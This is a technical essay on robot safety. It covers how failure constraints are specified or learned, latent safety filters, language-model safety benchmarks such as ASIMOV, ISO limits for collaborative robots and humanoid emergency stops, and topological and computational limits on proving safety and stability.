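All the proofs and tests so far assume that someone has already written down the failure set. For the cart it was a wall, and for the drones a floor or a ceiling. Manganaris and colleagues call a specification the starting point for every roboticist who wants to use formal methods. But a robot in a kitchen or a hospital ward has to avoid many events that nobody has expressed as a function of its state.

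### From a joint limit to "do not spill"

A joint limit is easy to write as a constraint. If an elbow may bend at most 2.5 radians either way, the safety margin is 2.5 − |q|, where q is the joint's angle. A sensor in the joint measures q, and it is clear what counts as a violation.

Some rules about a robot's surroundings are nearly as simple. *A Formal Methods Approach to Safe, Composable, and Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Belta, 2023) describes two robots that cook and serve hot dogs, where one robot must never get close to the grill. In another task, an arm carrying an object must keep its gripper within 30 degrees of vertical.

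A tilt limit is a poor way to write "do not spill". Suppose a cup is 8 cm wide and the coffee in it is 1 cm below the rim. If the arm accelerates the cup sideways at a steady a m/s², the coffee's surface settles at a slope of a/9.8 and rises by 4a/9.8 cm at the edge. The cup therefore spills once a exceeds about 2.5 m/s², even if the arm holds it upright. The limit also restricts how the arm can carry an empty cup, which cannot spill. An exact rule would need the coffee's level and motion as state variables, which the arm's joint sensors do not measure.

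Training a policy for speed makes such gaps worse. If the rule limits only tilt, training will favour fast, upright movements that spill the coffee, because the failure set does not include spills.

"Do not put the knife near the child" is harder still. A program has to recognise the knife and the child, and a person has to decide how near is too near and whether a knife in its sheath counts. Temporal logic doesn't help with this. The formula "G not near" is as short as the one for a joint limit, but it relies on a labelling function to determine whether "near" is true in each state.

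The constraint "do not startle the patient" depends on what the patient expects, which no sensor measures. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) argues that current standards define safety narrowly, with a focus on hardware, and should also cover psychological and social harm. Startling a patient would then count as a failure, but someone would still have to express that as a condition a program can check.

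### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

People often find it easier to perform a task safely than to write down the rules that make it safe. Inverse constraint learning tries to recover those rules from people's behaviour. It assumes that an expert maximises a known reward while respecting an unknown constraint, so any path that would have earned more than the expert's must break the constraint somewhere.

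Suppose the reward is higher for shorter routes, and an expert carries a tray around a rug instead of across it. The method infers that something on the direct route is forbidden. This one demonstration is not enough to determine whether the robot should avoid the whole rug or only its curled edge. If the expert walked around the rug out of habit, the inference is wrong.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) reviews several methods of this kind. Some no longer require a known reward, but they still assume that the demonstrations are at least locally optimal for some task. Others learn a control barrier function from an expert, which requires known dynamics.

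Labelling requires less of the expert than writing equations does. Someone who cannot write an equation for a spill can still see in a photograph that there are sweets on the table.

### A safety filter that works from camera images

Nakamura and colleagues use such labels to build a latent safety filter. They first train a world model on recorded movements. The model encodes camera images and joint readings as a latent state z and predicts how each action changes z. The recordings must include failures, since otherwise the model could not predict them.

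Next, they train a classifier ℓ(z) on images that people have labelled as safe or failed. The training loss is

max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for a safe image and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for a failed one,

where δ is a positive constant. This pushes ℓ above δ for safe images and below −δ for failures, so ℓ can replace the hand-written safety margin.

The last step is to learn a safety value V with the discounted recursion of Fisac and colleagues, using ℓ as the margin and the world model in place of the robot. If the model predicts several possible next latent states, the recursion averages their values. This step requires no real spills, because the world model simulates all the movements. At run time, a learned safety policy takes over whenever the predicted V after the proposed action is at or below a small threshold.

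The difference between ℓ and V is clear in a simulated task where an arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one failed attempt, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. V had already become negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, a problem for which a grid solver can compute the true viable set. The image-based filter wrongly rated 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A filter given the car's true state and the true failure set wrongly rated 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. The team also ran each filter's safety policy from 250 starting states from which a perfect controller avoids the obstacle. The image-based policy avoided it from 240 of them and the true-state policy from 246.

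The block-task experiment compared the latent filter with one that estimates the discounted risk of failure and rejects actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Both filters were applied to a policy already trained with a penalty for knocking over the red blocks. The table gives the results for 50 starting positions.

| Filter | Lifted safely (%) | Knocked a red block over (%) | Neither (%) |
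|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Risk limit 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| Risk limit 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Halving the risk filter's limit prevented three more accidents in 50 attempts but stopped the arm from finishing most of the other attempts.

In the hardware test, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded movements, of which 1,000 were random, 150 lifted the bag safely and 150 spilled sweets. The researchers labelled the spills by hand. They also deliberately trained a bad policy by demonstrating an unsafe grip on a secretly sealed bag.

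Without the filter, the bad policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four of 15, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. A good policy spilled a single Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. With only 15 runs, though, four failures are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 51%.

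The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours. With bags of M&M's, which are stiffer, it failed to prevent spills of two of the three varieties tested. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar, but that the model could not predict how they would move.

### When the classifier or the world model is wrong

Even an exact solution of the recursion would protect the robot only from what the classifier labels as failure, and only within the model's predictions. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their trained filter has no formal guarantee.

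If the classifier labels some safe states as failures, the filter is too cautious but still protects the robot. If it misses some real failures, the robot may enter them, and the safety policy makes this more likely because it chooses the action with the highest V. Suppose a spill is unavoidable and the robot can choose among 100 movements. If the classifier has an independent 1% chance of missing the spill after each movement, there is a 63% chance that at least one movement looks safe, and the safety policy will then choose one that does. The filter can therefore miss failures far more often than the classifier's error rate on test images suggests.

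World models produce the same kind of error. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a model that, in an unfamiliar situation, predicted that the robot would teleport from a near-failure state to a safe one. A filter trained on such predictions overestimates safety, even for known failures.

Another weakness is that the recursion uses an average. If an action leads to V = 1 with probability 0.9 and to V = −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8. The block experiment used a threshold of 0.4, so the filter would allow this action despite a 10% chance of failure. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the worst case over several samples could replace the average.

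The encoder may also discard information the filter needs. If a full bag and a nearly empty one have the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, so it will be either unsafe for the full bag or too cautious with the nearly empty one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses this to measure how much caution an encoder forces on any filter that relies on it. It compares training the classifier on a finished world model, adding the safety labels to the world model's training, and giving the filter a separate encoder trained only on the labels.

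Some errors can be detected while the robot runs. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next camera image. It uses an adaptive form of conformal prediction to turn recent errors into a region around each new prediction. The filter uses the lowest V in that region, so it becomes more cautious when the model predicts badly. But this comparison cannot detect a wrong label, because the model may predict a spill perfectly while the classifier labels it safe.

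A learned failure set also fixes one person's idea of failure in advance, and a new constraint normally means computing a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one filter for many constraints by treating randomly chosen training images as situations to avoid. At run time, the user gives the filter an image of the situation the robot must avoid. The user still has to anticipate the danger and have an image of it.

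### Rules in ordinary language

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the term semantic safety for common-sense constraints, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or giving peanuts to a guest with a nut allergy. Nobody could supply a labelled image for every such danger in a household. They recall that when someone asked roboticists in 2009 about building in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the answer was that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Models that process language and images can now take rules in English directly.

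Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to test how well models apply such rules. They used a language model to invent risky situations from photographs of homes and offices and from hospital injury reports, and people judged which instructions were undesirable. The right answer often depends on context. For example, picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

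They also generated "constitutions", lists of written rules that go into the model's prompt. With the best one, the model agreed with people's judgments 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or none. Automatically amending one generated constitution to add nuance raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. People can read and edit such rules, unlike a classifier's weights. But even with the best constitution, the model disagreed with people in about one situation in six, so it does not enforce a constraint in the sense used so far.

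*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark as ASIMOV-2.0. In written scenarios, the best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging how an action would change the risk, where the top score was 74%, and worse still with video. In one test, a model received a robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and had to point at the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Small, fast models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem for robots that have to react quickly. All the models improved when they had more time to reason.

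Another question was when a robot could last have prevented the injury in a video. This is in effect the moment the situation left the viable set, judged by humans instead of computed by a solver. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, enough time for an arm moving at 1 m/s to travel 75 cm.

Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which the human raters disagreed too much. This is sensible because a benchmark needs correct answers, but those are also the cases where it is hardest to say what the constraint should be. The scores therefore measure how well models follow a consensus when one exists.

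Google DeepMind's newer robotics systems use language models to supervise the robot as well as to answer questions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a reasoning model refuses to send unsafe commands to the model that moves the robot, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can stop the robot if someone comes too close. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that this model outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The announcement of the next version, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), also lists safety among the improvements.

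These tests are closer to real use than multiple-choice questions, but they also have limits. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient because it doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that a test that resets the robot after each episode does not show that the robot can physically recover.

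Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards, which include physical, operational and semantic measures, to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Two independent safeguards that each miss 10% of dangers would together miss only 1%. But the second safeguard doesn't help if both depend on the same camera and it fails to detect a child.

### Force, speed and distance limits for robots near people

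Safety standards are a much older source of constraints for engineers. They usually replace a vague aim, such as not hurting people, with quantities that an inspector can measure. Jindal and colleagues' benchmark draws on ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the rules for shared workspaces.

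One approach in these rules lets the robot touch people but limits the force. ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 N of sustained force on the chest and 280 N in a brief impact, but only 65 N of sustained force on the face. A simple model of a collision turns a force limit into a speed limit. If the chest behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is v√(μk), where v is the speed of impact and 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂ for the masses of the person's upper body and the arm. With k = 25,000 N/m, an upper body of 40 kg and an arm of 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and the 280 N limit gives a speed limit of about 0.63 m/s. For a 2 kg arm, the speed limit is about 1.3 m/s.

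The other approach is to keep a distance and stop before any contact. The required distance is calculated as it was for the cart and the wall, but it also includes how far the person moves. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The arm's controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and braking takes another 0.3. The person covers 0.64 m in that time and the arm 0.25 m, so the controller has to begin reacting while they are at least 0.89 m apart, plus an allowance for measurement error.

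Both rules fit easily into a safety filter, and Belta suggests encoding ISO's standards in a formal language. But the rules don't account for what the robot is holding. A force limit that works for a padded gripper would be useless if the gripper held a knife, so a person has to assess the risks of each installation, including the tools and the task.

Standards also cover how reliable the protection must be. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, checks robots' safety-related control systems against standards that include ISO 13849. Level d of that standard, a common requirement for industrial robots, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To demonstrate this at 95% confidence by testing alone, one robot would have to run for about 340 years without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of simple, duplicated components.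 They cannot do that for a neural network that recognises people, so a network with a good benchmark score still cannot replace a certified sensor.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The emergency stop is the simplest safety function on most machines. Pressing it on an industrial arm cuts the power, and brakes lock the joints in place. This works because the arm needs no control to remain safe.

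An emergency stop button that cuts power to a standing humanoid makes it fall over. If the robot fell like a rigid rod 1.7 m tall, its head would hit the floor, or a person, at about 7 m/s, so pressing the button would cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

To stop, a walking robot has to put its foot in the right place. The simplest model of walking treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, with the body as a weight at a fixed height h on top of a light leg. A robot moving at speed v can come to rest over its foot only if it steps v√(h/9.8) ahead of its centre of mass. At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, that is 30 cm. If there is no floor at that spot, as at the top of a staircase, the robot cannot stop with that step.

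Standards for electrical equipment distinguish between cutting the power at once (category 0), stopping under control and then cutting the power (category 1), and stopping but leaving the power on (category 2). An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. For a humanoid, category 1 could mean kneeling or sitting down before the motors switch off. Standing still does not qualify, because the motors have to keep working to balance the robot. According to Google, ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work when the area is clear. That is useful, but it does not qualify as an emergency stop if the humanoid stays standing.

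Kneeling is a backup policy whose base region is resting on the floor, so the robot has to stay in states from which it can kneel. The stop also needs a working battery, sensors and controller. Someone may have pressed the button because one of these failed, so at least part of the stopping system should be independent of the policy that was driving the robot.

ISO is preparing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have legs or balance on wheels. By mid-2026 the standard had reached the committee draft stage, when committee members comment on the text, so its requirements may still change. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard.

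BSI, the British standards body, says existing standards were not enough because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial sites. The new standard will apply only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It will not cover humanoids that do housework, although a fall onto a child is most likely in the home.

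### Safety functions that learn, under EU law

A learned safety filter must also meet legal requirements. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. For most other machines, manufacturers can assess compliance themselves. The rule covers the component that provides the safety function, so it does not apply to a learned task policy if a conventional sensor and brake provide that function.

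The regulation also requires manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A filter whose safe region grows as it collects data, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, would need limits that the manufacturer has justified in advance.

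It is less clear whether a network counts as self-evolving if the manufacturer freezes its weights before sale. The filter in *When World Models Lie* fits the description better because it adjusts how conservative it is while the robot works, although it does so to reduce the risk from a bad model.

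## When the properties conflict or cannot be decided

Designers usually want a robot to reach a goal as well as avoid certain states. One policy can do both in the example of the cart and the wall. But in a room with a pillar, no continuous policy can avoid the pillar and bring the robot to its goal from every starting position.

### Why one pillar is enough

A policy is continuous if a small change in the state changes the action only slightly, which is true of most neural-network policies. Suppose a continuous policy makes the goal asymptotically stable.

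1. The region of attraction has no holes. Draw any closed loop inside it and let every point on the loop move as the policy commands. All the points approach the goal, so the loop shrinks to a tiny loop beside the goal without tearing or leaving the region.
2. The free space around the pillar has a hole. A loop around the pillar cannot shrink to a point without crossing the pillar.
3. If the robot reached the goal safely from every start, the region of attraction would be the whole free space. But one has a hole and the other does not, so some starts must fail.

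For an obstacle hanging in mid-air, the argument uses a closed surface around the obstacle instead of the loop. The result also holds for systems with momentum, because adding velocities to the state does not remove the hole. *Stability and stabilization* derives the result from a theorem of John Milnor and illustrates it with a dog that has to get round an obstacle to reach a motionless cat. The dog should go left from some positions and right from others, so its choice must change abruptly somewhere in between.

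The goal is still reachable from every start, since both ways around the pillar lead there. But these routes cannot all be combined into one continuous rule.

Adding a constraint can even remove the obstruction to a continuous policy. The directions in which a camera can point form a sphere, and no continuous policy can turn the camera to a chosen direction from every other one. *Constrained Stabilization on the n-Sphere* (2019) points out that forbidding one round zone of directions makes such a policy possible, because a sphere with one piece removed can be stretched flat into a plane. Forbidding a second zone leaves a hole in the plane, which makes the policy impossible again.

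### Accepting a few bad starts, or adding a switch

One approach is to accept the failures but make them rare. In *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, Koditschek and Rimon (1990) constructed navigation functions for this purpose in spaces with any finite number of round obstacles. These functions have their only minimum at the goal and their highest value on every wall, so a robot that always moves downhill never hits a wall. The robot can still stop at a saddle, which attracts it from some directions and repels it in others. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) cites their result that each obstacle creates at least one saddle.

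In a flat room, a robot ends up at a saddle only if it starts on a particular curve, and a randomly placed robot has zero probability of starting there. A robot that starts close to the curve still reaches the goal, but takes longer. If its deviation from the curve grows tenfold every second, a micrometre becomes a metre in six seconds. *Sensor-Based Reactive Navigation in Convex Sphere Worlds* (Arslan and Koditschek, 2016) presents a policy of this kind that uses the robot's sensors, and proves that it avoids collisions and reaches the goal from almost every start.

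*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that in some tasks every continuous policy violates the safety constraint. Suppose a car is too close to an obstacle in the middle of the road to brake in time, but can still swerve around it. If the policy changes continuously from swerving left to swerving right as the starting state varies, then from some state in between the car does neither and crashes. The usual random policy samples its action from a single normal distribution, which steers the car towards the obstacle when it is centred between left and right. The paper's algorithm uses a mixture of several normal distributions, so the policy can centre one on each swerve.

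A policy can also switch from left to right at a line, but if position measurements are off by up to 2 cm, a robot near the line may alternate between the two commands and make no progress. Hybrid controllers avoid this by storing the chosen side and switching only when the other side becomes better by a fixed margin. The stored choice must change discontinuously. A recurrent network whose memory varies continuously only adds dimensions to the state, which doesn't remove the hole in the state space.

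Adding random motion is another way to resolve the conflict, since a small push is enough to move a robot off a saddle point. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) proves that a smooth policy with added noise can stabilise the goal in any connected region with a smooth boundary, under a definition of stability suited to random motion.

### A controller that stops behind the obstacle

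Lyapunov functions prove stability, and barrier functions prove safety. A control Lyapunov barrier function is meant to prove both. It is positive on the unsafe set, and at every other state except the goal, some action lowers it. Braun and Kellett prove in *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions* that a smooth function of this kind can work from every safe start only if the unsafe set is unbounded, such as the entire region beyond an infinitely long wall.

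The same paper also applies a published recipe for building such functions to a square obstacle with rounded corners. When the robot approached a corner on its way to the goal, only starting points exactly in line with the corner failed. When it approached a flat side, the function had a local minimum behind the obstacle, and starting points near the line failed too. These failing points fill an area, so it is no longer reasonable to assume the robot will avoid them by chance.

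The more common approach keeps the two functions separate and combines their conditions in a quadratic program. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) showed that this also creates traps. The following example uses the numbers from the paper's simulations.

A robot in the plane chooses its velocity u directly. Its goal is at (0, 0), and a pillar of radius 1.5 m has its centre at (0, 3). Let

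V = 3x₁² + ½x₂² and h = ½(r² − 1.5²),

where r is the robot's distance from the pillar's centre. At every moment, the controller picks the u and w that minimise |u|² + 5w² subject to

V′ ≤ −V + w and h′ ≥ −h.

The number w is the amount by which V may miss its required rate of decrease.

If the robot is instead at (0, 4.5), touching the pillar on the side away from the goal, then V = 10.1, h = 0, V′ = 4.5u₂ and h′ = 1.5u₂. Without the pillar, the controller would move the robot towards the goal at about 2.2 m/s. The barrier condition requires u₂ ≥ 0, but a positive u₂ would increase both V and the effort. Moving sideways would at first change neither V nor h, so it would only add effort. The controller therefore chooses u = 0, and the robot stops 4.5 m from its goal.

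If something pushes the robot 17 degrees round the pillar, V rises to 10.4, so the controller moves it back to the stopping point. The controller does the same from anywhere on the pillar's edge within 66 degrees of that point. In the simulation, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the pillar, never reached the goal.

Reis and colleagues prove that, for a robot that controls its velocity directly, such stopping points lie where the gradients of V and h are parallel. A stopping point attracts the robot if the curve of constant V bends more sharply there than the obstacle's edge. This condition also fits Braun and Kellett's examples, because a flat side doesn't bend. With the rounder function V = ½x₁² + ½x₂², the 17-degree nudge would lower V from 10.1 to 9.9, and the robot would slide round the pillar to the goal.

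### Giving safety priority

The program includes the variable w because the safety and stability conditions can conflict. At (0, 4.5), no velocity lowers V without also lowering h. If both conditions were strict, the program would have no solution and the motors would receive no command. The usual scheme therefore keeps the safety condition strict and uses w to relax the stability condition, with a penalty that depends on the weight on w.

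This priority is right for adaptive cruise control, where a car should give up its chosen speed to keep its distance, but it is less satisfactory when the task requires precision. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas) gives the example of a docking spacecraft, which may avoid every collision and still fail its mission because its orientation is slightly wrong.

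Relaxing the stability condition can leave a steady error even with no obstacle nearby. In a system with one state variable x that changes at the rate x + u, deviations grow unless the control u corrects them. With V = ½x², the same relaxed condition and a weight of 5 on w², the system settles 0.63 from the goal, because near the goal a missed decrease in V adds less to the objective than correcting it would. Raising the weight to 500 reduces the error to 0.063, but no finite weight removes it.

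To remove the trap behind the pillar, Reis and colleagues let the controller rotate V around the goal as the robot moves. An extra barrier condition keeps the gradients of V and h from lining up near the obstacle. They prove that if the robot's actions can push its state in every direction, no stopping points remain on the edge of a convex obstacle. In their simulations, every trajectory reached the goal.

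The topological argument still applies here, because the angle of rotation is a continuous memory. By symmetry, a robot that starts exactly in line behind the pillar doesn't rotate V in either direction, so it stays on the line and never gets past. The method is still an improvement, because the starting points that fail now form a thin set rather than an area.

Later papers study these traps in more general settings. Tan and Dimarogonas locate all possible resting points for a broad class of systems and propose a modified program. They trace the difficulty to modular design, in which engineers choose the safety and stability functions separately. With several obstacles, Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, find that traps can also form where the boundaries of two safe sets meet. Designing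 the safety and stability functions together avoids some of these conflicts. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, give conditions under which a compatible pair must exist.

### Properties that no general algorithm can decide

Even when nothing prevents a robot from having a property, it may be impossible to find out whether it does. For linear systems this is easy, because fast algorithms can check stability and controllability. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, showed how quickly this changes when a system has two linear pieces:

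x' = A₊x if cᵀx ≥ 0, and x' = A₋x otherwise.

For robots with a linear controller that changes its gains at a threshold, deciding whether every trajectory converges to zero is NP-hard.

Stability is difficult to decide because two pieces that are each stable alone can be unstable in combination. Suppose one piece sends (a, b) to (2b, 0) and the other sends it to (0, 2a). Either piece alone brings every state to zero in two steps, but alternating them turns (0, 1) into (2, 0) and then (0, 4). Blondel and Tsitsiklis add two state variables that make the system switch between its pieces in an order set by the starting state, much as the digits of a binary fraction can encode any sequence. To establish stability, an algorithm then has to account for every possible order, and there are 2ᵏ orders of length k.

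If the system also has an action, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no program can finish with the right answer for every system in the class. Blondel and Tsitsiklis prove this both for whether one given state can be reached from another and for whether every state can be brought to zero.

Blondel and Tsitsiklis's proof that reachability can be undecidable uses a puzzle that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. Given pairs of words, such as (1, 12) and (21, 1), the puzzle is to decide whether some sequence of pairs spells the same word in both positions. These two pairs do, since 1 followed by 21 and 12 followed by 1 both give 121. In Blondel and Tsitsiklis's system, the signs of the actions select the pairs, and the dynamics append the chosen words to two running numbers by multiplying by a power of ten and adding. The system can reach its target exactly when the two numbers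 can be made equal, so a program that always decided reachability would also solve every such puzzle. According to *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000), 22 state variables and two pieces are enough to make reachability undecidable.

Blondel, Bournez and colleagues proved the corresponding result for stability in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*. Their systems multiply the state by a matrix and then clip each coordinate to between −1 and 1, as a simple recurrent neural network might. Whether all deviations from zero die away is undecidable, although checking this for small deviations is still easy because the clipping has no effect near zero.

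These limits also apply to learned policies. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) considers a robot whose next state is simply the network's output. Its ReLU network carries out one step of a primitive computer that stores only a line number and two counters but can perform any computation. Running the closed loop therefore executes the computer's program. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a loop ever enters a failure set would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The network needs only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

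Checking a property of a single pass through a network is decidable but can be slow. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues, whose proof others later repaired, that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a region bounded by linear inequalities produces an output in another such region. A counterexample is easy to verify once found. Each ReLU is either on or off, and for a fixed pattern the network is linear and easy to check, but a network with 100 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

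### Proofs that remain possible

These theorems show that no algorithm can always finish with the right answer for every system in a class. Blondel and Tsitsiklis warn in their survey against concluding more than that, since people routinely solve many NP-hard problems in practice. The proofs also depend on unusual systems. To encode Post's puzzle, the state has to store ever longer numbers exactly, which no robot's sensors or motors could do.

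A verification program can therefore leave some cases undecided. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) encloses the reachable states in a larger set, as forward reachability does with boxes, so it sometimes cannot determine whether the system is safe.

Blondel and colleagues describe a program that confirms stability for every clipped system that is stable. It first checks stability near zero, then computes where the whole box of possible states goes after one step, two steps and so on, and stops when the clipping no longer has any effect. If the system is unstable, the program may run forever, and there is no way to tell while it runs whether it is about to finish. If the matrix is symmetric, another method can always determine whether the system is stable.

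Engineers also choose the system, which the theorems don't take into account. They don't need a verdict on every possible policy, because they can discard one they cannot verify and train another. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* outlines a way to make the proof easier by splitting it in two. For the cart, a theorem prover would first show that it never hits the wall if every command leaves it enough room to stop. A network verifier would then check that the policy gives such a command in every state where one exists. The first proof doesn't involve the network, and because it covers unlimited time, the second check doesn't have to follow the cart through time. If the second check fails in some region, engineers can retrain the policy there or have a fallback controller take over.

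Designers can also choose a network whose structure makes verification easier. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) uses networks that combine linear functions by taking minimums and maximums. For a linear system with such a controller, the time to compute the exact set of states reachable in one step grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. The paper's program ran up to 5,000 times as fast as a leading general tool on the same networks, and the boxes it computed to bound the reachable states had 0.08 to 1.42 times the area of the tool's boxes. However, the system's dynamics must be linear, and predicting many steps ahead still requires chaining many one-step computations.
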